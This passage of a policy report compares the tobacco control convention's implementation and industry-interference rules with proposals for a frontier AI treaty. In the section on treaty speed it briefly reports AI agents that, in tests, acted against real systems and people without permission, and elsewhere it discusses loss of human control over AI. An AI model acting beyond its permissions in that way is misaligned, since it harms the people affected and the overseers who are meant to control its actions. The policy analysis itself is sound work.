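Türkiye shows the risk of judging countries by their laws. Smoking there fell after the 2008 law but then returned to its earlier level, even though the country had a full set of measures. Patchy inspection and rising incomes are likely reasons. Over a roughly similar period, smoking in China fell by a few percentage points under much weaker laws. That decline is slow for a country with China's resources, and close to half of Chinese men still smoke, but China's recent trend is better than Türkiye's.

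Indonesia has the strongest reasons to stay out of the convention. Cigarette taxes supply about a tenth of the government's tax revenue, and factories that roll clove cigarettes by hand employ large numbers of workers. Television stations can still show cigarette advertisements late at night. About two-thirds of men use tobacco, and the rate has barely changed in a decade. Yet Indonesia's 2024 rules raised the minimum age for buying cigarettes to 21 and banned the sale of single cigarettes. PAHO also lists it among six countries that have adopted strong smoke-free laws since 2022. On paper, Indonesia now has a national smoke-free law of a kind that China still lacks after two decades as a party to the convention.

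### More help or more pressure

Supporters of the convention mostly see the gaps as unfinished work. Hagen, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Report Reveals that Tobacco Control Treaty Progress is Slipping*, present a report by the campaign group ASH Canada, which found that progress had slowed and that the world would miss its target date for reducing tobacco use. They call on governments to speed up. Several facts support this view. Strong measures seem to reduce smoking where governments adopt them, as Gravely and colleagues found. A hundred more countries adopted pictorial warnings without any threat of punishment, and fining a government that lacks inspectors would not provide them.

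The opposing argument is that these gaps arise because the treaty has no penalties, so governments can take credit for joining and put off whatever is expensive or unpopular. The missing reports and pack warnings fit this view well, and so does China. More money and training would do little there, because the government already has plenty of both and earns a large income from cigarettes.

The European Union is a rough comparison. Its 2014 tobacco directive requires pictorial warnings over 65 percent of the front and back of cigarette packs. The European Commission can sue a member state that ignores the rule, and the court can impose fines. All 27 countries have adopted the warnings. But the EU's auditors found large differences in how national authorities fought illegal cigarettes. The threat of court action therefore seems to work better for getting rules into law than for getting officials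 to act on them.

The EU's system, in which a court can fine member states, would be hard to copy worldwide. EU members accept the court's authority as part of a package that includes access to a very large common market, and the tobacco convention offers nothing comparable. China, which seems to have wanted only a broad treaty, might well have refused one with fines. The parties have so far chosen a milder, voluntary scheme in which they review each other's work and offer support. This should help a health ministry that wants to do more but lacks the staff, though a government that does not want scrutiny can decline to take part.

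## Keeping the tobacco industry out of policymaking

Article 5.3 of the convention requires parties to protect their tobacco-control policies from the commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, note that no other treaty of its kind aims to manage the risks posed by a particular industry. Much of the convention depends on this rule, because advertising bans and health warnings take effect only when a government writes them into law, and a company that helps write the law can weaken it enough to have little need to evade it.

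### What governments should do

Article 5.3 is one sentence long, so in November 2008 the Conference of the Parties unanimously adopted guidelines on how to apply it. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* are based on the premise of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Cigarette companies earn more when people smoke more, while tobacco control aims to reduce smoking. The guidelines contain 34 detailed measures under eight recommendations.

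| Subject | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Teach all branches of government, and the public, how the industry interferes |
| Meetings | Meet companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible |
| Partnerships | Refuse joint projects, voluntary codes and companies' help with drafting laws |
| Conflicts of interest | Keep industry employees off advisory committees and treaty delegations; forbid officials to take gifts or hold tobacco investments |
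| Information | Make companies report their marketing, lobbying and political donations |
| Charity | Accept no donations and endorse no "socially responsible" projects |
| Incentives | Give no tax breaks or other privileges |
| State-owned firms | Treat them like any other company, and separate tobacco policy from running them |

A ministry can still meet a manufacturer to discuss, for example, how to print a new health warning, as long as it discloses the meeting. It should not let the manufacturer draft the regulation or run an anti-smoking campaign in schools.

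The recommendation on state-owned firms is the hardest to follow for a country like China, whose state monopoly regulates and sells tobacco and helps coordinate the country's work under the treaty.

The legal force of Article 5.3 and its guidelines is easy to overstate. The article creates a duty, but only "in accordance with national law", and it sets no minimum. The guidelines only encourage parties to follow them "to the extent possible". *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 2025 defence of the rule, attributes the words about an irreconcilable conflict to the article, but they appear only in the guidelines. A government that did nothing would be in breach, but one that took a few weak steps would be hard to fault in law, even if the guidelines were used to interpret the article.

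### Lobbying in a new market

A company that moves into a new market brings its lobbyists and lawyers. If it can keep the country's laws weak, it gains the kind of market that the treaty's common minimum standards were meant to eliminate.

*'They have a right to participate as a stakeholder'* (Hirpa, Ralston and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from Ethiopia, where Japan Tobacco International bought the state tobacco monopoly. It paid $510 million for 40 percent in 2016 and $434 million for another 30 percent in 2017. The company pointed to Ethiopia's double-digit economic growth, so it probably came for the growing market and not to escape rules elsewhere. It soon had a role in government. In 2019 Ethiopia signed a memorandum with the company on fighting smuggling, which covers training and sharing information with the customs service.

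The same year, Ethiopia's parliament passed one of Africa's most comprehensive tobacco laws. It limits officials' contact with the industry but leaves out the recommendation against partnerships. Hirpa and colleagues do not show that the company asked for the omission, but a ban on partnerships would have been hard to reconcile with the memorandum.

A legal challenge by British American Tobacco's subsidiary in Uganda delayed the country's 2015 tobacco law until May 2017 (Male, Ralston and colleagues, 2022, *‘That is a Ministry of Health thing’*).

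Companies can also move their lobbying from one part of a government to another, which political scientists call venue shopping. A company that the health ministry refuses to meet can go to the finance or trade ministry, where officials care more about revenue and jobs. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that the measures governments had adopted because of the treaty typically covered only health ministries. Such measures leave other ministries open to lobbying and may shift more of it to them.

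### How widely countries apply the rule

Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Implementing the World Health Organization* that 102 countries had reported at least one measure in line with the guidelines by 2025. That is a little over half the parties. Fooks and colleagues counted 104 about a decade earlier, so there has been little visible progress, although the two counts may not cover the same reports.

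Having one measure in place is also a weak standard. Fooks and colleagues checked 155 parties against 24 of the 34 detailed measures and found only 16 percent in place. Most of those were general rules on political donations or officials' conflicts of interest that governments had introduced independently of the treaty. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because governments' reports were sparse and the researchers emailed 104 parties but received only 15 replies.

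The most recent comparison of tobacco industry interference across countries is Global Tobacco Index's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), which covers 100 countries. Civil-society groups in each country answer 20 questions under seven headings, such as unnecessary meetings, benefits to the industry and conflicts of interest. They score each answer from 0 to 5, for a maximum total of 100, and a higher score means more interference. The 2025 edition covers events from March 2023 to March 2025.

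Of the 90 countries that also had a score in 2023, 46 got worse and 34 improved. Nine countries have now written Article 5.3 into their tobacco laws, most recently Peru. But at least 20 governments worked with the industry, often to combat smuggling, and 17 of them had not joined the protocol on illicit trade. Lawmakers in 14 countries promoted the industry's interests. Japan Tobacco International lobbied Japanese embassies in at least seven countries, including Bolivia, Egypt and Tanzania, to promote its business there. A company entering a new market can therefore also get help from its home government's diplomats.

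Global Tobacco Index's *Global Rankings 2025* (2025) places four prominent non-parties near the bottom: Argentina is 87th, Indonesia 93rd, the United States 98th and Switzerland 99th. A powerful industry may explain both their scores and their absence from the treaty. Membership does not guarantee a good ranking, since Japan, a party from the start, is 96th.

### What an advocates' score can show

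The groups that score the countries usually campaign for stricter tobacco laws. They know local politics well, and nobody else collects comparable information on so many countries. But they have a reason to see industry influence behind decisions they dislike. For example, the 2025 report credits 46 countries with resisting the industry because they banned e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. But a health ministry might reject such a ban because it believes e-cigarettes help smokers quit, without any company persuading it.

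The scores also depend on how much information is public. Shields, Ball and colleagues, in *Aotearoa plummets from 2nd to 53rd in Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, acknowledge that interference is often hidden and that the available information varies by country. A country with an active press and good access to official records may therefore look worse than a secretive one. Brunei, an absolute monarchy, has by far the best score, 14. It is hard to tell how much of that score reflects clean policymaking and how much a lack of public records.

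The split between 46 and 34 could also be due to chance. If each of the 80 countries' scores had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The index gives good reason to think that protection is not improving overall, but only weak evidence that it is getting worse.

### Health ministries and the rest of government

Interviews with officials give a better idea of why the rule fails. In 2019 Male and colleagues interviewed 35 people in Uganda, most of them government officials. Uganda's law is strong as written. It requires anyone involved in tobacco policy to avoid the industry unless contact is strictly necessary, and it bans partnerships and incentives.

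Officials in the health ministry knew these rules well, but those in trade, agriculture and revenue had only a vague idea of them, and several regarded tobacco control as the health ministry's job. Some of their resistance came from their duties rather than from ignorance. A trade official said protecting businesses was part of the ministry's responsibility, and an agriculture official said the ministry could not keep the tobacco industry out of its meetings. Training would do little to change the minds of officials whose job is to help tobacco growers.

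Training might work for others. The interviewers brought printed copies of the guidelines, and one trade official who read them during the interview immediately saw that the recommendation against preferential treatment applied to the ministry's own work.

Ethiopia has a different problem, because one of its own rules conflicts with the convention's rule on protecting policy from the industry. A 2004 cabinet directive requires ministers who draft a policy to consult widely and make sure that "all opinions are reflected". Officials told Hirpa and colleagues that they therefore had to invite the tobacco industry to comment on tobacco laws, and that the cabinet would otherwise have held up a draft. Customs officials also saw the company as an ally against smuggling, which does cut into its sales. But a company that helps run enforcement also gains regular access to officials and can use the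 threat of smuggling to argue against higher taxes.

India has no policy covering the whole national government. The health ministry adopted a code of conduct in 2020, but it binds only officials under that ministry. States have gone further on their own, beginning with Punjab in 2015, and 23 states and territories had a policy by 2025. Bhojani and colleagues studied 17 of them through a survey and group discussions with 258 people. In nine states, awareness of the policy was mostly limited to health officials. Only six or seven states had a working oversight committee. One state government sent its order to every district head, but only five passed it on to other departments.

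The Indian policies seem to have had some effect. Participants said that visible interference had fallen and that some agencies had used the policies to turn down tobacco money. This evidence is only suggestive, because tobacco-control groups helped recruit the participants and companies may have become more discreet.

*Norms, rules and policy tools* (Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, 2022) compared 115 interviews from Ethiopia, India and Uganda. Most officials outside health agreed that cigarette companies and public health have conflicting interests, but they were much less aware that this conflict was supposed to change whom they met. Governments had given them little practical help. Neither Uganda nor Ethiopia had explained which meetings with the industry count as "strictly necessary", and India's national code mostly repeated the wording of the convention's guidelines.

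Uganda still ranks tenth and Ethiopia sixth in the 2025 index. Practice may have improved since the 2019 interviews. A good score may also reflect a good law and few reported scandals, and reveal little about what happens in the trade ministry.

### New Zealand's reversal

New Zealand fell from second in the 2023 index to 53rd in 2025. In 2022 it had passed one of the world's strictest tobacco laws, which would have sharply cut the number of shops selling tobacco, reduced the nicotine in cigarettes and banned sales to anyone born after 2008. A new coalition government took office in late 2023 and repealed these measures early the next year, before they took full effect. It then halved the excise tax on heated tobacco, against the advice of the health ministry and the Treasury. Officials had warned that the main beneficiary would probably be Philip Morris International, the country's only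 supplier of heated tobacco.

Shields and colleagues also describe a document that the responsible minister, Casey Costello, reportedly gave to the health ministry, containing policy advice that resembled the industry's arguments. Costello first denied the document existed and later told parliament she did not know who had written it. Journalists got access to it only after the Chief Ombudsman intervened, and its author remains unknown. The Cancer Society, which scores New Zealand for the index, also counted at least ten connections between the industry and people in government.

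This evidence is troubling but circumstantial. *Looking back and planning ahead* (Hoek, Waa and colleagues, 2025) found that coalition politicians defended the repeal with arguments about prohibition and illegal trade that tobacco companies often use. Politicians who dislike regulation could arrive at the same arguments on their own. The Global Tobacco Index found no tobacco money in New Zealand's donation records.

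New Zealand was also less well protected before its drop in the ranking than the drop suggests. In August 2026 Melissa-Jade Gregan and colleagues published a study of 21 interviews with politicians, officials, journalists and health experts. Gregan explains in *NZ falls short on protections against tobacco industry lobbying* (Almeida, 2026) that New Zealand had essentially applied only one of the 34 measures: the health ministry and customs service kept registers of their meetings with the industry. The politicians knew little about Article 5.3, and when they avoided tobacco lobbyists, they did so mainly for fear of bad publicity.

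The interviews took place between March 2021 and May 2023, according to *New Zealand* (2026), a summary by the French campaign group National Committee Against Smoking. New Zealand was therefore near the top of the index while it had almost none of the recommended safeguards. Philip Morris had also approached public hospitals in 2018 and 2019, offering heated tobacco for trials to help smokers quit. The head of one hospital said it had no policy on dealing with the industry. Before 2023, New Zealand's tobacco policy seems to have been protected mostly by the attitude of the governments in office, and an election was enough to change that.

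In May 2025, an opposition party proposed a bill to write Article 5.3 into law. A later parliament could repeal that law too, but it would have to do so openly.

### The Geneva conference of 2025

The Conference of the Parties held its eleventh session (COP11) in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025. Delegates from 160 parties attended. WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025) lists 14 decisions, about half of them on elections, budgets and other routine business.

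The main decisions invite governments to act but do not require it. The liability decision invites the parties to consider 30 recommendations from an expert group on holding companies responsible in civil and criminal law. The *COP11 Synopsis* (2025) from ASH, an American campaign group, treats this decision as a victory, along with those on environmental damage and on measures that go beyond the treaty's minimum, such as bans on sales to everyone born after a certain year. The parties also called for more domestic funding and for tobacco-free United Nations premises.

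*'Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference' Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) reports that other proposals stalled. A ban on plastic cigarette filters failed to win enough support. So did a proposal on disclosing what tobacco products contain, and delegates agreed only to an informal consultation group. The longest dispute was over e-cigarettes and other new nicotine products. Brazil proposed stronger measures to prevent nicotine addiction, while Saint Kitts and Nevis offered a text closer to the industry's view that such products help smokers quit. After many hours of debate, the parties postponed the issue to their next session, in Yerevan in 2027.

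Campaigners blamed the industry. Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a public health organisation, called the interference unprecedented and the make-up of some delegations "a bit out of control". ASH described several parties as friendly to the industry or infiltrated by it. The National Committee Against Smoking's *COP11 outcome* (2025) accused manufacturers of working through delegations. Andrew Black, the acting head of the treaty's secretariat, promised to do more against interference but attributed the postponement only to a failure to reach consensus.

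The clearest evidence of industry involvement comes from Honduras, whose foreign ministry invited British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International to a meeting to coordinate the country's position for the conference. TobaccoTactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, from a research group at the University of Bath, quotes this purpose from the government's web page. Such a meeting hardly seems strictly necessary to regulate the companies.

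Lobbying does not always succeed. Brazilian tobacco associations lobbied the national commission on the treaty, and politicians from tobacco-growing states travelled to Geneva, but Brazil proposed the stricter text on nicotine anyway. Industry-funded groups had praised an earlier proposal by Saint Kitts and Nevis, but that does not show that a company wrote the new one. Governments also sincerely disagree about e-cigarettes.

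The need for consensus makes the problem worse, because a company can block a decision by persuading a few governments, and it can concentrate on those where it has the best access. Corporate Accountability (2025), a campaign group, urged every delegation to file a declaration of interests when it registered. This would help to identify delegates with industry ties, but not governments that had already agreed their position with a company at home.

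### Whether exclusion is fair

Tobacco is legal, and in most fields a government would consult a legal business before regulating it. Much of the protest around COP11 came from trade associations, growers and vaping groups. An Indian farmers' federation complained that growers were victims of decisions made "without their voice". An Asian vaping group that denies receiving industry funding said officials had misused Article 5.3 to shut out consumers. The commentator Christopher Snowdon, writing in the trade magazine Tobacco Reporter, contrasted the tobacco conference with the UN's climate conference in Glasgow, which fossil fuel companies could attend. Snowdon works for a think tank that has received tobacco money, but the contrast is accurate.

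Legal scholars make a more general case for letting business take part. Durkee's *Industry Lobbying and “Interest Blind” Access Norms at International Organizations* explains that most international organisations treat industry groups and public-interest groups alike. The United Nations inherited this practice from the League of Nations. About a tenth of the roughly 4,600 organisations accredited to its Economic and Social Council list business as a field of activity. Durkee argues that industry groups supply practical information and may lobby less against a treaty at home if they had a say in it. Airbus and Boeing, for example, formed an association that helped shape a treaty on aircraft financing and then campaigned for states to join it. She therefore prefers better registration and disclosure to the kind of strict separation WHO has attempted. Berman's *Industry, Regulatory Capture and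 Transnational Standard Setting* adds that regulators often lack the expertise to write complex standards without industry, but warns that relying on industry risks capture, where the regulator ends up serving the companies.

Defenders of Article 5.3 reply that cigarette companies are not ordinary stakeholders. The guidelines cite a World Health Assembly resolution that relied on an expert committee's finding that the industry had deliberately subverted governments and WHO for years. Defenders also say that companies can still be heard, because the guidelines allow public hearings and necessary meetings. The National Committee Against Smoking's *COP11* responds to the charge of secrecy by saying that the conference works openly and under independent scrutiny. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* points to the United Kingdom, which applies the rule more fully than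 most countries and has some of the strongest tobacco policies. This is weak evidence for the rule's effect, since a government committed to tobacco control would probably do both.

The aircraft treaty is a poor model for tobacco. Airbus and Boeing wanted it to succeed because cheaper financing would help them sell aircraft, whereas a successful tobacco treaty reduces cigarette sales. Defenders of excluding the industry are therefore right to keep manufacturers out of treaty drafting and delegations. Their position is weaker on e-cigarettes, where a company might gain from smokers switching to a less harmful product, although the same companies still profit from smokers who don't switch.

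Growers and vapers have a better claim to a hearing than manufacturers, because a decision can affect their income or health directly. But the guidelines also cover groups that work to further the industry's interests, and it can be hard to tell which groups those are. According to TobaccoTactics, the major cigarette manufacturers set up and run the International Tobacco Growers' Association. Full disclosure of funding would help officials tell such a group from an independent one, so even strict exclusion depends on the disclosure rules that Durkee recommends. Most countries in the index have no such rules, and only 14 keep a register of lobbyists.

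## The case for a framework convention on frontier AI

The tobacco convention has 183 parties, although governments disagreed throughout the negotiations about how strict it should be. Many could join because it required little of them on some subjects and left details for later. Supporters of a similar treaty on frontier AI want states to agree early to general duties and a regular Conference of the Parties, then add protocols as they learn more about the risks.

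Villalobos and Maas, of the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, make the fullest legal argument in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. They compare a framework convention with the "piecemeal approach", in which states negotiate a separate, detailed treaty for each problem.

### Why start with general duties

Villalobos and Maas think rival groups could form if states negotiate separate treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with terms loose enough to protect their lead. Countries that felt excluded, perhaps led by China, might respond with a treaty on sharing the benefits of AI and strictly controlling its risks. Companies could then choose between two sets of rules. A single convention could contain general commitments on both safety and benefit sharing and leave the specifics to protocols.

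Regulators of a new technology face the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, they cannot foresee the technology's effects, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. A detailed treaty written now could lock states into the wrong rules for decades, because treaties with many members are hard to amend. A framework convention lets states wait for better evidence before writing detailed rules.

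General duties also tend to set a minimum without stopping governments from going further. Pictorial pack warnings, for example, have spread widely although the tobacco convention leaves them optional. Villalobos and Maas instead cite the convention's article on taxes, which is a weaker example because it names no minimum rate.

### A wide treaty with some specific duties

Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that a framework convention has drawbacks. Some governments will do only the minimum. Others will join the convention but not its protocols, just as most parties to the tobacco convention have so far not joined its protocol on illicit trade. A vague treaty can create "empty institutions", and the appearance of regulation may weaken demand for better regulation.

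Protocols also tend to come late. The table adds the tobacco treaties to the examples that Villalobos and Maas give.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between their entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
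| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Tobacco | Illicit trade protocol | 13 years |

The ozone treaties show that long delays are avoidable, but they are the exception. States often choose a framework convention because they cannot agree on anything more specific, and the same disagreements then slow the protocols.

Villalobos and Maas therefore propose a hybrid convention that would cover many subjects in general terms but impose specific duties from the start wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach. It set detailed rules on transport, and a protocol on liability followed later. For AI, the early duties could include a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that people could easily misuse. An international body would check compliance from the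 start. If states refused to accept this, the convention would at least create a basic system that the Conference of the Parties could extend without a new protocol. It would also list protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates.

The plan depends on how much states agree. Villalobos and Maas point to United Nations resolutions that call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to growing support for banning certain uses. But a government can endorse those words without accepting a ban on any particular system. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, so a ban on systems capable of long-term planning would threaten existing products.

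### Nine possible protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, sets out a more detailed plan. The convention would have three aims and could have nine protocols.

| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Share the benefits | Access to safe AI; AI for global public goods, such as vaccines; distribution of the economic gains |
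| Reduce global risks | Public safety; concentration of power; manipulation; military use |
| Make legitimate decisions | Decisions on future AI that affect everyone; public reflection on human-level and sentient AI |

The protocol on public safety would be an early priority because it deals with the most severe harms, which are people using AI as a weapon and humans losing control of it. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Governments could regulate first-tier systems, which pose negligible global risk, however they liked. Anyone developing or using a second-tier system would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards. These might include an outside safety evaluation and protection against theft of the model. Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run third-tier systems. Nobody could develop fourth-tier systems until adequate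 safeguards existed.

A political council would set the thresholds with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. If scientists disagreed about a system's risk, regulators would rely on the most cautious reasonable estimates.

The same rules could then suit different futures. If AI advanced slowly and safety research succeeded, most systems would need only national regulation. If AI advanced quickly and nobody knew how to control it, many of the most advanced systems would fall into the upper tiers, and even the joint laboratory would refrain from training the most powerful ones.

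This protocol would go far beyond the tobacco convention, which doesn't limit how many cigarettes a company can make. The plan follows a fairly easy first step with a very hard second one. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that it would require arguably unprecedented cooperation, and that the methods for judging a model's risk and tracking computing power need more research. Other proposals focus on safety from the start, such as the conditional treaty that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends.

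### What other treaties offer as models

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) looks for lessons in several existing treaties. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the report's contributors came from universities, public bodies and companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

The report takes little from the tobacco convention. It groups the convention with the International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on disease outbreaks, and draws a lesson about responding rapidly to cross-border emergencies. The lesson fits the Regulations, but the tobacco convention has no emergency procedures. A footnote also cites the convention as a model for ethical review, but the convention does not provide for that either.

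The other comparisons are more useful. Nuclear agreements combine inspections with technical help, and climate negotiators receive regular scientific assessments. The World Trade Organization settles disputes through binding rulings, and aviation and shipping have common technical standards. The report proposes a United Nations platform that could gradually create duties for states through conventions, and it cites the climate convention as an example.

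The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests a less demanding route through existing United Nations talks. It proposes a shared framework for evaluating frontier AI and a way to make national rules compatible. Neither would need a treaty, but a later convention could use both.

### How the treaty would limit relocation

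Suppose country A requires an outside safety evaluation before a company can deploy its next model, and the company considers moving to country B. Together, these proposals would discourage the move in four ways.

**Common minimum rules.** If B is a party, it must require a similar evaluation, so the company gains little by moving there. Under the safety protocol of Cass-Beggs and colleagues, B could not allow unacceptably dangerous AI anywhere in its "sphere of effective control".

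**Shared reporting.** A needs to know that B applies the rules, so B would have to let outsiders monitor its AI facilities. The World Internet Conference also recommends joint tests of advanced models and mutual recognition of test results, partly to stop companies from seeking out places with weak rules. These checks would be much stronger than the tobacco system, in which governments report on themselves.

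**Help for states with little capacity.** Country B may have nobody who can assess a frontier model. The agency that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose could license and audit companies there directly. The tobacco convention did not guarantee poorer countries any money, but the World Internet Conference suggests funding AI development through the United Nations and development banks.

**Penalties for hosting unsafe development.** The company might choose country C, which has not joined. Villalobos and Maas suggest that parties could open their markets only to those who meet international standards, and share some benefits of AI only with states that comply with the treaty. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose denying outsiders the computing power to build dangerous models. These measures would help create a norm against hosting unsafe development. The World Internet Conference proposes damage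 to a country's international reputation as a further penalty. The tobacco convention, by contrast, has no trade measures against non-parties.

The last of these is the most important, because an AI system made in C can harm people in A without being sold there. Cigarettes harm people in A only if someone brings them there, so A can protect itself fairly well at the point of sale. But someone in C could use an AI system to attack A's computer networks, and the company could also release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Closing markets would put pressure on a company that wants customers in A, but much less on a government or criminal group that does not.

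National laws are still far from a common minimum. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required a developer to have its model evaluated. Governments therefore agree fairly well on what to regulate, which should help negotiators, but a treaty would have to create most of the binding duties.

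### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, began work on it in spring 2022, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). The Council adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The convention is meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

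The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated its AI convention with the EU and 11 other countries. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the 11 were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries. No African state took part, nor did China or India. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* describes the convention as open to any country, but Villalobos and Maas point out that states outside the original group need the unanimous consent of the parties to join. They also warn that countries may not want to join a treaty they had little part in writing. India has stayed out of the Council's 2001 cybercrime convention partly for that reason.

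The Council of Europe (2026) reports that Albania became the 21st signatory of its AI convention in June 2026. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have also signed. But by late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, from the EU that May. The convention needs five, including three from Council members, so it is not in force. More time has already passed than the tobacco convention took to enter into force, even though that treaty needed forty ratifications.

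Its exemptions, which Villalobos and Maas list as national security, defence, private actors and activities before deployment, would also matter a great deal for frontier AI. Private companies build most frontier models, and some of the dangers could arise before deployment. Villalobos and Maas add that the convention focuses less on risks from advanced models and mostly repeats existing international duties.

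The exemption for private actors is partial. Each party must address the risks from companies, but it can either apply the convention's duties to them or take other measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's duties. The EU will do so through its AI Act, which has specific rules for general-purpose models. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". A company could therefore face quite different rules in places that made the same formal commitment.

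The Council wrote this convention to protect human rights, so its gaps do not show that a treaty aimed at frontier AI would fail. The slow ratification is more worrying, because it suggests that countries can be slow to join a treaty even when its duties are light.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is another test of whether states can reuse this form of treaty. The World Health Assembly adopted the legally binding agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but left its most disputed part for an annex. The annex would commit countries to quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

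Unlike the tobacco convention, the agreement cannot go ahead without this second text, because no country can ratify it until the annex is ready (EU Reporter, *‘Last piece of the puzzle’ in the WHO pandemic agreement delayed*, 2026). Negotiators failed to finish in time for the May 2026 Assembly and, according to WHO (2026), asked for up to another year.

Progress since then has been slow. In September, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and some delegations said there was no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). That month, one of the agreement's architects warned against delay (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). France's ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, then joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan,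 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). In mid-November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

The agreement shows that states can still adopt a broad health treaty, but that postponing a dispute does not settle it. States could have let the main text enter into force first. But countries that expect to supply pathogens probably have little reason to commit before they know what they will receive in return.

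An AI convention could run into the same problem, because countries without frontier developers may refuse strict safety rules unless they also get access to AI and a share of its profits. Cass-Beggs and colleagues favor negotiating safety early but say talks on benefits can proceed in parallel. They also argue that governments will promise to share the gains more readily before anyone has made them. The pandemic talks suggest that linking safety and benefits too tightly could delay agreement on both.

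### The objection that treaties are too slow

The tobacco convention took more than four years from the first formal talks to its entry into force, not counting the years of preparation. If talks on an AI convention opened in January 2027 and kept to that timetable, the convention would enter into force around May 2031, probably without any protocols.

AI changes much faster than that. The World Internet Conference notes that language models went from basic dialogue to advanced mathematical reasoning in less than three years, and that treaty talks take years while the technology changes monthly or even weekly. Some risks are already visible. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described AI agents that, during tests, had acted against real systems and people without permission. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute recorded 19 such events in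 ten evaluation runs.

Supporters reply that duties can be specific from the start. Under the hybrid plan, states could ban the most dangerous systems and check compliance before adopting a protocol. Deadlines could speed up the remaining protocols, and the Conference of the Parties could update some rules itself. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt the convention and its first protocols as soon as possible, with a core group joining the safety protocol first.

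This reply addresses the delay after a convention enters into force better than the delay before it, because specific duties give governments more to argue about. The tobacco negotiators reached consensus partly by using vague wording, which an AI treaty with firm bans could not rely on.

A small core group is a better answer to the problem of speed, because companies build most frontier models in only two countries, the United States and China, but both would have to join. Anton Leicht, a critic of this approach whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. If he is right, other states could bring a convention into force quickly and still leave out many of the most important developers.

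Governments can also act before a treaty is ready. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close gaps in their own laws without first agreeing on which AI capabilities to prohibit worldwide. Brazil similarly required pictorial warnings before the tobacco convention existed.

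## The case that frontier AI needs binding limits and inspection

The tobacco convention does not limit production, send inspectors or put pressure on states that stay out. Countries can accept this because each can still regulate the cigarettes sold on its own territory. Supporters of binding limits on frontier AI argue that the same approach would fail for AI. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or that its own developers cannot control, endangers people everywhere, including in countries with strict rules. They conclude that a treaty would protect nobody if it left even a few places where companies could develop such a model.

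Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for binding limits and inspection in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects AI to cause human extinction if companies keep building it as they do now. They estimate that a pause in the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and international inspectors, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons anyway. Scher and colleagues think the world cannot risk even one such failure with superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at every cognitive task.

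They also want governments to step in before a company trains a model, not only when it sells one. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Once a dangerous one exists, governments have to control every computer that could run it, which is much harder than controlling the few sites that could have trained it.

The case for binding limits and inspection depends on how severe the harm could be. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If the main harms are instead fraud or bad medical advice, they fall mostly on people in the countries where companies offer the service, and common rules at the point of sale would prevent much of the damage.

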